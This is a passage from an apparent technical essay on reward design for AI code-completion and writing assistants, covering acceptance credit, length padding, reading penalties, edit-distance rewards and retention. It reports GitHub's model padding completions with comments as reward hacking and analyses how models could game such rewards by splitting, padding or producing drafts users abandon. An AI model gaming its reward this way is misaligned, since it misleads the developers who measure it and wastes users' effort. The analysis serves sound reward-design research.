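| 6 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 1.57 | 2.95 | 1.15 |
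| 10 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 1.07 | 3.57 | 0.57 |

If accepting any part of a suggestion earns full credit, the model gains nothing by writing a second line. If only accepting the whole suggestion earns credit, every extra line lowers the reward, so the model does best by writing one line. A product uses this second rule if it rewards the model for its acceptance rate and doesn't let users accept part of a suggestion.

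If a suggestion earns credit for its length only when the whole suggestion is accepted, and each line has a 0.8 chance of being right, the expected credit for *n* lines is *n* × 0.8ⁿ. This is highest at four and five lines, which tie because the fifth line multiplies the credit by 5/4 and the chance of earning it by 4/5. In general, if each line is right with probability *r*, the best length is r/(1 − r) lines. A model whose lines are right 90% of the time earns the most by writing nine or ten lines, and one whose lines are right half the time by writing one or two.

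Credit for the correct opening lines of an n-line suggestion adds up to 4 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), which always rises with length. The model therefore loses nothing by including a tenth line, even though that line is right only 11% of the time. Subtracting a reading penalty for each line fixes this. The fifth line adds 0.33 on average and the sixth adds 0.26, so a penalty of 0.3 per line makes five lines the best length. A penalty of 0.1 would raise the best length to ten lines, and a penalty of 0.5 would lower it to three.

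Developers can also apply these rules to existing code before any user sees a suggestion. In *Full Line Code Completion*, Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues (2024) tested a JetBrains model by invoking it at chosen points in finished files. Their "perfect lines" measure credits only suggestions that match the real code completely, while "matched ratio" gives partial credit for matching symbols. When they restricted the system to candidates that reached the end of a line, perfect lines in Python rose from 13% to 21%.

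### How acceptance favours short suggestions

Mozannar and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for each acceptance can also earn more by showing a roughly correct multi-line suggestion one line at a time. In the example, five lines shown together earn 0.8 points under the first rule. Shown one after another until the first wrong line, they earn 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 + 0.33 = 2.69 points, although the user gets the same code. If the model is instead rewarded for each correct line before the first error, it earns 2.69 points either way.

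Mozannar and colleagues used their acceptance predictor to rank shortened versions of 164 correct Python solutions. Its tendency to rank shorter text higher depended on what the prompt contained. Each prompt had a problem description followed by zero to three lines of the solution, and the median solution was seven lines long.

When the prompt included some code, the top-ranked version was no more than a fifth as long as the full solution for over 60 problems, compared with about 33 if lengths had been spread evenly. When the prompt contained only the description, the lengths of the top-ranked versions were spread almost evenly from very short to complete (p = 0.53 in a test for any difference from an even spread), so the predictor seems to have had no consistent preference for any length. It didn't favour complete solutions, although they would have been the most useful choice each time.

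The predictor has other limitations besides its reliance on suggestions that Copilot had shown. It scored each suggestion from numerical summaries of the prompt and the text, which could have biases that a fine-tuned language model would not share. The experiment only ranked existing text and didn't train a model on the predictor's scores. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the predictor would score the accepted one higher only about 70% of the time.

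Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) report in *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* that programmers at Meta accepted single-line and multi-line suggestions at a similar rate of about 29%. Multi-line suggestions were 16% of those shown but supplied 42% of the accepted characters. On average, each one shown produced about 3.8 times as many accepted characters as a single-line suggestion (42/16 divided by 58/84), but a reward of one point per acceptance would value the two kinds equally.

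Meta might still have lost acceptances if it had lengthened every suggestion, because its tool offered several lines only at selected places, such as the end of the block of code that the programmer was writing, or when she asked for them. Multi-line suggestions also took a median of two seconds to generate at first, and programmers often typed past the point where one would have appeared. The share of keystrokes saved by single-line suggestions fell from 9% to 8% when the longer ones arrived, but the total share saved rose to 13%, and a better model later raised it to 17%.

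One Meta engineer complained that suggestions often started with good lines but continued with several lines of unwanted code. If a product offers only full acceptance, users have to accept everything and delete the end, or reject the whole suggestion and lose the good lines. A reward that counts only full acceptance treats that rejection as a complete failure. Partial acceptance lets users keep the useful part, and giving credit based on the length they accept lets the model learn which part was useful.

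### When longer text earns more

Credit by length creates the opposite incentive, to pad suggestions. If `sum(prices)` has a 60% chance of acceptance, its 11 characters earn an average of 6.6 points at one point per character. Adding the comment `# add up all the prices`, with two spaces before it, makes the suggestion 36 characters long. Even if the comment lowers the chance of acceptance to 55%, the average reward triples to 19.8. The padding would increase the average reward as long as the chance of acceptance stayed above about 18%.

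A reading charge does little to prevent this, because the user accepts the padding along with the code. To stop the comment from raising the reward, the charge would have to exceed 0.53 points per character, which would also remove nearly all the reward for `sum(prices)` alone. Giving the comment no credit works better, because the padded version then earns 0.55 × 11 = 6.05, slightly less than the original.

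People seem to have little use for generated comments on their own. Excluding rare kinds of content, *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?* (2024) found the lowest acceptance rates for completions of comments and strings. When a suggestion attaches a comment to useful code, the user has to accept or reject both together, so they may accept a comment they would have rejected alone.

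To avoid favouring short suggestions, GitHub stopped relying so heavily on acceptance rate and added other measures, including accepted-and-retained characters, which count accepted text that stays in the code. The new model it described in October 2025 scored 20% higher on that measure and had a 12% higher acceptance rate. If the model showed as many suggestions as before, each accepted suggestion left about 7% more text in the code on average (1.20 / 1.12 = 1.07), so most of the gain came from more frequent acceptance.

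An early version of GitHub's model trained with reinforcement learning padded its output with comments. GitHub called this reward hacking, meaning that the model earned a high reward in a way that didn't serve the reward's purpose. GitHub responded by adding "comment guardrails" that penalise unnecessary commentary.

GitHub lists retained characters among the measures it uses to compare models in live tests, but it does not say that it trained on a reward for them, so such a reward may not have caused the padding. It describes the training reward in terms of quality (valid code in the project's style), relevance to the surrounding code, and helpfulness in reducing manual effort. Any of these could favour length if fuller answers are wrongly scored as more helpful. Whatever the cause, a developer who gives credit by length should expect padding and decide in advance which characters earn no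 credit.

### Charging for the reading

The charge of 0.3 per line in the example was arbitrary. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, derive a charge from the time a person spends. For a suggestion of *L* characters, their reward is

- **accepted:** (1 − α)·L − β
- **ignored:** −α·L − β
- **nothing shown:** 0

Here α is the time needed to read a character divided by the time needed to write one, and β is the fixed cost of looking at the suggestion, in the same units. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the suggestion earns more than silence when

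p > α + β/L

This is another display threshold, and it falls as the suggestion gets longer because the fixed time for eye movements is spread over more characters. Chitnis and colleagues, designing for a device that recognises handwriting, estimated that writing a character takes 521 milliseconds, reading one takes 40, and two eye movements take 60 in total. With those values, the threshold is about 10% for a five-character suggestion and 8% for a twenty-character one.

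The fixed penalty also discourages a model from splitting its code into several suggestions. In the earlier example, a user who sees five lines together reads all five, for a penalty of 1.5. If the lines appear one at a time, she sees each new line only when the previous one is right, so she reads 3.36 lines on average, for a penalty of about 1.0. A penalty based only on lines read would therefore favour up to five interruptions over one. A fixed penalty of more than about 0.21 points per suggestion reverses this.

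To measure how much suggestions actually slow typing, Chitnis and colleagues asked nine people to type 42 sentences with and without suggestions, and compared how long they took to press the same key in the same place. A suggestion delayed the next key by 21 milliseconds on average, and longer suggestions did not cause longer delays. Correct suggestions delayed it by about 9 milliseconds and wrong ones by about 50. This implies that α should be zero, and that β should be larger for wrong suggestions.

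Because suggestions slowed people down so little, the best policy in the researchers' simulation was to show the top suggestion every time, however unlikely it was to be right. They don't recommend this, because people dislike constant suggestions, so people must care about something besides typing speed. Suggestions would probably slow programmers down more. The participants were copying sentences they had been given and could recognise a match at a glance, whereas a programmer has to work out whether five unfamiliar lines are correct.

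A designer can instead subtract credit for text that the user would have to delete. *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) gives a suggestion one point for each token the user would keep and subtracts one for each token she would delete. The method chooses where to end a suggestion by sampling many completions from the model and treating each as something the user might be trying to write. It picks the cut-off with the highest average score across these possibilities and does not penalize tokens beyond it.

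If everything after the first wrong line is also wrong, the method applies the display threshold b/(a + b) to each line in turn. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, a line needs a 50% chance of being right, so the example suggestion would stop after its third line (51%) because the fourth has only a 41% chance. With the reward of 0.75 and penalty of 0.25 from Cursor's published example, the threshold would fall to 25% and the suggestion could run to six lines.

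On finished code files, the method gave a better balance of correct and incorrect characters than showing a fixed number of lines or stopping when the model's probabilities fell too low. It took between one second and one minute per suggestion, which is too slow for live use. Johnson and colleagues had some success training a faster model to imitate it, but they didn't test the suggestions on users.

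### Are the untaken words negatives?

When a user takes two lines of a five-line suggestion, the other three look rejected. She may have disliked them, but she may also have found it quicker to type the rest herself, or stopped to think. What she writes next is better evidence of what she wanted. If the suggestion was `sum(prices) / len(prices)` and she took only `sum(prices)`, typing ` / len(prices)` by hand would show that the part she left out was right. Starting a new line would suggest that she wanted a total, not an average.

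Text can also help without being used. De Moor, a co-author of the JetBrains study, raises this possibility in an earlier paper, *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024). A rejected suggestion with the wrong arguments might still remind a programmer of the function she needs. But she may also never have looked at the words she didn't accept. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021) makes this point about people writing emails, who often dismissed a list of suggestions by continuing to type.

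The treatment of untaken text matters more than it might seem, because of how a policy gradient works. The log-probability of a suggestion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single reward for the whole suggestion pushes every token in the same direction. If a user takes two lines of five and the suggestion earns +2, training makes the three untaken lines more likely as well. To prevent this, the developer has to give each part its own score:

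Δθ ∝ Σᵢ Ψᵢ · ∇θ log πθ(aᵢ | s, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

where aᵢ is the *i*th line or token and Ψᵢ is its score. Suppose the user takes lines 1 and 2 and then writes a different line 3. The choices are:

| Treatment | Lines 1 and 2 | Line 3 | Lines 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive reward for the suggestion | More likely | More likely | More likely |
| Every untaken line negative | More likely | Less likely | Less likely |
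| Only the first disagreement negative | More likely | Less likely | No direct change |

The last treatment fits the evidence best. The model wrote lines 4 and 5 to follow its own line 3, which the user never had in her file, so her choice tells us little about whether they followed line 3 sensibly. Alibaba Cloud's penalty for rejected sequences of edits follows the same rule.

Leaving lines 4 and 5 unscored brings back the problem of length, because the model isn't penalized for going on too long. A small reading penalty on every line shown, accepted or not, discourages this. If the user typed nothing that disagreed with line 3, the reading penalty should be the only one on that line too.

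### Typing out the suggested text

Sometimes a user types exactly what the model suggested instead of pressing Tab. This was uncommon among the students who used Clover, but a reward that counts these cases as ignored penalises suggestions that were right.

Editors can detect when a user types out a suggestion because they already track whether typing matches it. VS Code has a setting that leaves a suggestion unchanged while the user types it without deviating, and JetBrains built "seamless overtyping" so that the grey text doesn't blink. *An Ensemble Approach to Personalized Real Time Predictive Writing for Experts* (2023) describes a writing assistant that stores a list of candidates and, after each character, shows one that matches what the user has typed. If a product logs each of these displays separately, a user who types two characters and then presses Tab could appear to have ignored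 two suggestions and accepted a third. The team should join such records before it calculates any reward.

How much credit a suggestion deserves when the user types it out herself depends on what the reward is for. Typing it out is at least as good evidence about the text as an acceptance, because she took the trouble to type every character. But it is weak evidence that showing the suggestion helped, since it saved her no typing. The formula of Chitnis and colleagues counts the time she spends reading the suggestion against it and gives it no credit. De Moor and colleagues' measure of completed code counts only symbols inserted by the tool, so it would also give no credit.

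A product with a separate filter can use both answers. The model that writes the text gets full credit for a match, and the filter learns that this user didn't need help then. If she types `su` and then presses Tab, the text was right for all 11 characters of `sum(prices)`, but the suggestion saved her from typing only nine. Where one model decides both what to write and whether to show it, a small positive score is a reasonable compromise. The match should also be long enough to be informative, since a typed `s` matches many suggestions.

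### Partial credit without an acceptance

Another approach gives partial credit for resembling what the developer went on to write. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *NES*, describe a system that suggests a programmer's next edit, which more than 20,000 developers use at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. One model predicts where the next edit will be and another writes it. The reward for the written edit has three tiers:

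| Generated edit | Reward |
|---|---|
| Exactly matches the logged edit | 1.0 |
| More than 0.5 similar to it | 0.5 × similarity |
| Anything else | −1.0 |

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. An edit that is 0.9 similar earns 0.45, less than half the reward for an exact match, so the reward still strongly favors getting the last details right. The reward changes most sharply at the boundary between similar and wrong, where an edit just above 0.5 earns about 0.25 and one at 0.5 loses a full point.

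The reward depends on how closely the model's output matches an edit recorded while the developer worked, not on her response to a suggestion. This avoids having to interpret silence, because every recorded edit provides a target whether or not she would have pressed Tab. But the reward also penalises a different edit that she would have accepted, and it gives as much as half a point to a near miss that might contain a serious bug, since changing `<` to `<=` in a long function barely affects the similarity score.

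For the four-billion-parameter model that Ant Group deployed, reinforcement learning with this reward raised exact matches from 24.6% to 27.7% and average similarity from 90.3% to 91.4%. However, accuracy at recognising when to leave the code alone fell from 88.5% to 86.3%. Partial credit might contribute to this drop, since a small unnecessary edit could still count as similar. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because the same accuracy fell further, from 89.4% to 81.6%, for the location model, whose reward is 1 for the right place and −1 for any other.

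Chen and colleagues also give credit by length when they report how developers responded to the finished product. They multiply the acceptance rate by 1.84, the average number of lines per acceptance, to get an "equivalent acceptance rate". This raises the rate from about 24% to 43.44% for edits and from about 28% to 51.55% for locations. The adjusted figure is the number of accepted lines per 100 suggestions, so it would pass 100% if users accepted 55 of those suggestions.

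## What does the distance between a draft and the user's edited version measure?

When a user accepts two lines of a five-line suggestion, the log shows which lines she kept, but if she edits a draft email before sending it, the log can also show what she wanted instead. Writing assistants collect many pairs of drafts and edited versions. A common way to turn a pair into a reward is to count the changes, on the assumption that a draft needing more changes was worse.

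### Counting the changes

The usual count is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Suppose an assistant writes "Send it Friday" and the user changes it to "Send it by Monday". A program finds the distance by filling in a grid, where each cell holds the distance between the first few words of the draft and the first few words of the edited text:

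| | (nothing) | Send | it | by | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Send | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| it | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Friday | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each cell is the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (delete a word), the cell to the left plus 1 (insert a word), and the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus 1 if the two words differ (substitute or keep a word). The bottom right cell is the distance, 2. The user inserted "by" and replaced "Friday".

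Counting characters instead of words gives 6, because "by" and its space add three characters and changing "Fri" to "Mon" replaces three more. Either way, the distance is the smallest number of edits that could turn the draft into the final version, however many the user actually made. If she tries three other wordings and then restores the original, the distance is 0.

### Dividing by length

A raw count makes long texts look worse than short ones, so developers often divide it by a length. The choice of length matters most when the user adds or removes a lot of text:

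| What the user does | Changes | Divided by draft length | Divided by final length | Divided by the longer of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 30 words to a 10-word draft | 30 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cuts 30 words from a 40-word draft | 30 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

If the reward is the negative of the edit distance divided by the draft's length, the penalty for a draft that is too short is four times the penalty for one that is too long, so the model learns to write more. Dividing by the final version's length has the opposite effect.

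Dividing by the draft's length also lets the model lower the normalized distance by padding the draft. If it adds ten words of filler to the 10-word draft, the user can overwrite the filler as she writes her 30 words. She still makes 30 changes, but the normalized distance falls from 3.0 to 1.5. Dividing by the length of the longer text prevents this, because the user's 40-word version is the longer text in both cases. It also keeps the normalized distance from exceeding 1.

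### From correcting translations to learning from edits

Machine translation researchers used edit counts to estimate how much work translators do to correct a computer's output. The translation edit rate (TER) counts the word changes needed to turn the output into a reference translation, counting a moved block of words as one change. A later variant, HTER, uses the translator's corrected version as the reference. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, describe both as attempts to measure effort, a narrower aim than measuring quality.

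In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) give an assistant the goal of minimising the total distance over all rounds. In each round, the assistant writes a draft, the user edits it, and the distance is the Levenshtein distance between the two versions, measured in tokens. If the user changes nothing, the distance is 0.

The CIPHER method does not change the language model's parameters. After each substantial edit, it prompts the model to describe the preference behind the edit in a short phrase, such as "bullet points, brief". It stores these phrases and adds them to the prompt for similar tasks later. If the user changed little or nothing, CIPHER keeps the description it had used for that draft, because a model shown no edit will wrongly describe the user as having no preference.

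GPT-4 played the user in the main experiments. When GPT-4 was simply asked to edit, it changed every draft, including those that already met its preferences, so Gao and colleagues first had it judge whether the draft needed editing. Over 200 rounds, the best versions of CIPHER cut the total distance from 48,269 tokens to 32,974 for summaries and from 31,103 to 8,391 for emails. For an assistant given the true preferences, the totals were 6,573 and 1,851.

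Three people also edited 20 summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from the assistant that knew the preferences. They were applying a style the researchers had assigned, so the test doesn't show how they would edit their own work.

### Three training signals in one edit

A developer who can retrain the model has more options. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that one edit supplies three kinds of feedback that researchers usually study separately. Let *x* be the request, *y* the draft and *y′* the edited text. As in KTO, let r(y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] measure how much more likely training has made a text.

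- **Imitation** treats the edited text as the right answer. Training maximises the average of log π(y′ | x).
- **Preference** assumes only that the edited text is better than the draft. Training maximises the average of log σ(β[r(y′) − r(y)]), the DPO formula.
- **Cost** uses the distance. A separate model, *f*, learns to predict the distance for any draft. Training then minimises the average of f(x, y) + β·r(y) over drafts that the policy writes, where the second term keeps it close to the original model.

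Misra and colleagues prove a guarantee for each. The first two guarantees assume two things about users. First, if the ideal policy gives text A four times the probability of text B, users turn B into A four times as often as they turn A into B. Second, users have at least some minimum chance, γ, of producing the best text from any draft. Together these imply that editing closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the distribution of texts and the ideal. If γ is 0.3, a gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.35 or less.

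Under these conditions, imitation learns to write the text users produce after one round of editing. More data can't close the gap between that text and the ideal, so imitation works well when users edit thoroughly or the original model was already close to the ideal. Preference learning can come arbitrarily close to the ideal even if each edit is a small improvement, but it needs drafts and edits that cover the kinds of text the trained model might write. The cost method can also come arbitrarily close, and its guarantee doesn't need the assumption about how users edit. It does need a distance that is simple to predict and logged drafts that include texts like the ideal ones.

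The first part of the assumption oddly excludes a perfectly consistent user, who turns B into A and never the reverse, because the ratio has to be finite. It describes a user who makes occasional mistakes. More importantly, the "ideal" policy in all three guarantees is the one with the lowest expected edit distance, after allowing for the term that keeps it near the original model. The proofs therefore show how to reduce editing, but not whether less editing means better text.

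### Why an unedited draft disappears from preference training

An unedited draft is often the best result a writing assistant can get, but the preference method learns nothing from it. The gradient for one pair is

β · [1 − σ(β(r(y′) − r(y)))] · [∇ log π(y′ | x) − ∇ log π(y | x)]

If the user changed nothing, y′ and y are the same text, so the last bracket is zero. If users send 60 of 100 emails unchanged, preference training uses only the other 40. Suppose the unchanged emails are all meeting invitations and the edited ones are all replies to complaints. Training then does nothing to preserve how the model writes invitations, and updates from the edited replies may alter it.

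A milder version of this affects every edited draft. The model writes from left to right, so the words before the first change have the same probability in both texts and cancel out in the preference loss. If the user changes "by Monday" in "Send it by Monday", the loss gives no credit for "Send it".

The other two signals still include drafts that the user approved without editing. Imitation makes the model more likely to produce those drafts, and the cost method records each one as an example with a cost of 0. A team that wants to keep training on preferences can add the imitation loss, or train on unedited drafts with a method such as KTO, which accepts unpaired examples.

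### What happened when the methods were compared

Misra and colleagues compared the methods on the two tasks from Gao's work, using only simulated users. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the drafts, and a larger Qwen model edited them to fit a hidden list of preferences, such as "question answering style, direct, concise". The training logs held 20,000 summaries for one task and 10,000 emails for the other. Each log had two versions, one with full edits that applied every preference on the list and one with partial edits that applied a random selection each time.

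The researchers then tested each trained model for 200 rounds, repeating the experiment three times. The test user always edited fully, so the columns below differ only in the edits used for training. The cost is the number of changed words divided by the length of the draft.

| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
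| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation behaved roughly as the theory predicts. On summaries, it nearly halved the edit distance with full training edits and barely reduced it with partial ones, although the results for partial edits varied a lot between runs. On emails, preference learning gave the same result regardless of which user had supplied the edits. On summaries with full edits, however, it did worse than no training, which its guarantee does not predict.

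Part of the problem may be that models trained with the preference loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off each output where the repetition began. The average cost can exceed 1 only if some edited summaries are longer than their drafts. This would happen if the cut left a short fragment, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

The fourth method adds the imitation loss to the preference loss. Its summaries needed by far the least editing, but it barely reduced the editing that emails needed when the edits were partial. Misra and colleagues suggest that they may have weighted the two losses badly, because they chose the weights by how well the model predicted held-out edits rather than by how much editing its drafts needed.

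The last method trains all three models and chooses among them during use. It favours the model with the lowest average edit cost so far, with a bonus for models it has seldom tried. It has to use the weaker models in some rounds, so it rarely matches the best one, but it avoids the worst failures. Across the four settings, each combined method's largest shortfall from the best method averaged 0.16, against 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for preference. The broad pattern held when a different language model simulated the test user.

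The paper analyses the cost method, but the researchers didn't run it, citing implementation difficulties. The results therefore support learning from edited text but don't show what happens when a model trains directly on users' edit distances.

The nearest evidence comes from a much simpler task. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. When only an exact match earned a reward, models that had almost no chance of producing the quotation never learned it. A reward based on Levenshtein distance gives partial credit for coming close, and they report that rewards of this kind can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before. However, the target in their task was fixed, whereas a user's edited version depends on the draft the model gave them.

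### Bad drafts with small distances

A single wrong word can matter more than several clumsy ones. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a draft that states an experiment's temperature as 273 K when it was 298 K. If the draft reads "The reaction ran at 273 K for an hour", correcting it changes one word in nine, a distance of 0.11. If another draft has the right temperature but says "took place" where the user prefers "ran", correcting it takes two changes in ten words, a distance of 0.20. Training a model to minimise this distance would therefore favour the draft with the wrong temperature. This is an inference from the formula, since Fang and colleagues didn't train a model on edit distance. The preference method works better here because it compares each draft with its own correction, and so makes "298" more likely than "273".

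Users also stop editing when a text is good enough. If a draft has ten faults and the user fixes three, the distance reflects only those three. A model trained on that distance would learn how much people are willing to fix, and it could look best on the tasks where users are most rushed. The simulated users who edited only partially provide direct evidence of a related problem, which is that a model trained to imitate edited texts copies whatever faults users leave in them.

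Even a careful editor may settle for something she wouldn't have written. Asked to decline an invitation, she might have typed two sentences. The assistant gives her six, and she changes the date and sends the message. The distance is small because the draft has anchored her edit. Training a model to imitate her final version would treat the six sentences as what she wanted, and training it to minimize the distance would teach it to write drafts that people settle for. In *Beemo* (2024), a collection of machine-written texts revised by expert editors, the core content stayed the same even in heavily edited texts. Anchoring could explain this, but the content would also have stayed the same if it had been right. A team could separate the two explanations by asking some users to write the same text without a draft, then measuring how far the assistant's drafts are from what they write.

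### Abandoned drafts

The worst draft may have a distance of zero. If the user reads it, gives up and closes the window, she has made no edits. Both Gao and Misra's setups treat an unedited draft as one the user was content with, and neither models a user who walks away. The same judgement can also produce a very large distance if she deletes the draft and starts again in the same box:

| What the user does | Imitation | Preference | Cost |
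|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the draft unchanged | Makes it more likely | Learns nothing | 0 |
| Abandons it, and the log shows no edits | Makes it more likely | Learns nothing | 0 |
| Deletes it and writes her own version there | Learns her version | Prefers her version | Near the maximum |

In the second row, the preference method is protected because it ignores unedited drafts, but the other two methods would reward failure. Suppose users send 30 of 100 drafts unchanged, abandon 20 and edit the other 50, with an average distance of 0.3 between draft and edited version. If abandoned drafts count as zero, the average over all 100 is 0.15. If the model then gets worse and users abandon ten more drafts that they would previously have edited by a distance of 0.8 each, the average falls to 0.07. A model trained to minimize this average could therefore improve its score by making its weakest drafts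 so bad that users abandon them.

No published experiment here reports a model learning to do this, but the incentive follows from how the reward is calculated, and a product can easily remove it. The product needs to log whether the user sent, saved or copied the text, and count a distance of zero as approval only if she did. It can then score an abandoned draft like an ignored suggestion.

### Good drafts with large distances

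Some long edits barely change the content. If a user swaps two 50-word paragraphs, the Levenshtein distance can be as high as 100 words, because it has no operation for moving text. Changing prose into bullet points or expanding every abbreviation can also produce a large distance without correcting any facts. Training a model to reduce this distance would mainly teach it the conventions that take the most typing to apply. That is useful if all its users share those conventions, but otherwise the model learns one group's taste.

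The distance also depends on who is editing. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, studied how clinicians revise notes drafted by AI. About 84.5% were moderate editors, whose revisions removed a net average of 16.5 everyday terms. Another 13.5% were heavy editors, whose net average was 133.2, probably because they restructured whole drafts. If every clinician revised the same number of notes, the heavy editors would account for more than half of the total reduction.

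Training on pooled distances would therefore give a small group of users a large influence. Comparing each distance with the user's own average would reduce that influence.

### Edits based on facts the model never saw

Edited clinical notes also pose a problem because they can contain correct information that the model could not have inferred from its input. A doctor may add a test result that came in after the assistant wrote its draft, or something a patient told her in the corridor. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 real encounters in which clinicians had edited AI-drafted notes, and estimated that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one such addition.

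To see what a model learns from these edits, the researchers built an artificial dataset from hospital records. Three small models drafted summaries of patients' stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match what a clinician had written for that patient. The researchers then trained each model to imitate the edited versions. Afterwards, the models used more of the clinical terms that clinicians had used, but their statements matched the patient's notes less well. They had learned to add the kind of detail that clinicians add, but didn't have the facts to get it right. Their scores on a five-point accuracy scale fell from 2.3 to 2.1, from 3.4 to 1.9 and from 2.9 to 2.0.

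The remedy was to split each revision into separate edits, have GPT-5.5 label them, and undo the ones that the patient's notes didn't support. Models trained on the filtered text kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the summaries for ten hospital stays. For eight of them, they found the untrained model's summary better supported by the notes than the one from the model trained on raw edits. For nine, the summary from the model trained on filtered edits was at least as good as the untrained model's.

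The labels were imperfect. For one of the three models, GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians 78% of the time about whether the notes supported an edit. It agreed with experts only 52% of the time about whether an edit reflected personal taste. Filtering out the edits labeled as personal taste as well had mixed results.

Jeong and colleagues tested only imitation. The preference method would probably have a similar fault, because it would train the model to prefer texts with unsupported details over texts without them. A reward based on edit distance would penalize the model for leaving out facts it could not have known.

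### Weighting edits by effort or meaning

Several researchers have tried to improve the count. Devatine and Abraham borrow a method from file compression, which saves space by replacing repeated stretches of text with references to earlier ones. Their distance is the number of extra pieces needed to describe the edited text to someone who already has the draft. A moved paragraph adds little to the distance, because one reference can cover most of it.

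Four accounting experts each corrected 200 AI-written answers, using reference material that they could paste in. The correlation with editing time was 0.71 for the compression distance and 0.68 for Levenshtein distance. When the reference material was counted as text the editor already had, the correlation rose to 0.81 for the compression distance and fell to 0.59 for Levenshtein. On a set of translations corrected by five professionals, the two measures did about equally well, perhaps because the editing software didn't support moving blocks of text.

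Fang and colleagues' knowledge-aware editing distance weights each change by its meaning, so correcting a fact, a method or a causal claim counts for more than changing the wording. In logs of people revising AI suggestions, it had a correlation of 0.69 with editing time, compared with 0.59 for Levenshtein distance and 0.58 for the compression distance. It explained about 47% of the variation in editing time, compared with about 34% for the other two.

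Both teams used editing time as the standard, so their results show that these distances are better measures of effort. But an important error can take little effort to fix. A scientist who knows the temperature was 298 K can correct a wrong value in two seconds, and if she misses the error, the editing time and all three distances are zero. Fang and colleagues trained a small model using their acceptance measure, not their distance, as the reward. Software stood in for the user, and the editing distance fell from about 15 to between 12 and 13 as a side effect.

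### Tests with experienced editors

The best evidence from real editors uses only the direction of the edit, not its distance. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) started with 1,282 paragraphs written by AI and revised by expert writers. They trained reward models to recognise the revised version as the better one, to predict quality scores from 1 to 10, or to do both. They then had an AI editing system produce several revisions of a text and used the reward model to choose among them. Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when its scores differed by more than one point.

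These editors were trying to improve the writing, so their edits avoid some of the problems with edits from ordinary use. An employee correcting an email before a meeting has less reason to fix everything. The test also used the reward model only to choose between finished texts. A writing model trained to maximise the reward model's score could learn to exploit any errors in the reward.

None of these studies trained a model on edits that people had made for their own purposes and then measured whether such people edited its drafts less. Until someone does, a product team has better grounds for training on the edited text, after removing abandoned drafts and unsupported additions, than for training on the distance. The distance is safer in Misra's switching method, where it helps choose between models that are already trained, because a model can't learn to exploit a number that isn't used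 in its training.

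## How long must accepted text survive before it counts?

Sending an email finishes it, so a writing assistant can compare its draft with the version the user sent. Code has no equivalent endpoint, since a programmer can press Tab to accept a suggestion, run the program, rename a variable and delete the line an hour later. A company that rewards retention therefore has to choose when to check whether the text is still there. Checking after 30 seconds gives a quick answer but misses later deletions. More of them show up if the company waits a day, but by then it may have replaced the model that wrote the text.

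### Accepting first and deciding later

Accepting a suggestion with Tab is often the easiest way to examine it, because once the text is in the file, the editor can check it for errors and the programmer can run it. Hutchison and colleagues collect earlier observations of programmers who accept a suggestion to adapt it, or accept it and then backtrack. The students they studied edited a suggestion straight after pressing Tab about as often as they left it alone.

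Other people accept suggestions without checking them, and the planted errors in Clover were designed to detect this. Students in a first-year Java course had 60 minutes to solve one standard exercise with single-line suggestions, and didn't know that some were deliberately wrong. A student failed one of these attention checks if she accepted the wrong line and left it unchanged. She passed if she pressed Tab to accept it and then immediately corrected it.

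The share of suggestions a student accepted with Tab was strongly correlated with the share of checks she failed (0.73). Students waited 12.2 seconds on average before acting on a suggestion. Those who waited longer failed somewhat fewer checks (−0.26), but with 55 students that correlation is too weak to be reliable. Failing the checks also had little to do with finishing the exercise (−0.17). Some students may have fixed the planted errors later, but the study didn't follow suggestions past the first response, so its data can't distinguish these students from those who never noticed the errors, which is what measuring retention is meant to do.

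Many professional programmers now let AI agents commit code (record it in the project's history) without a manual step. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes data from Cursor in which the share of developers who do this rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Some may still review the code before it reaches other people.

### Retention at a time horizon

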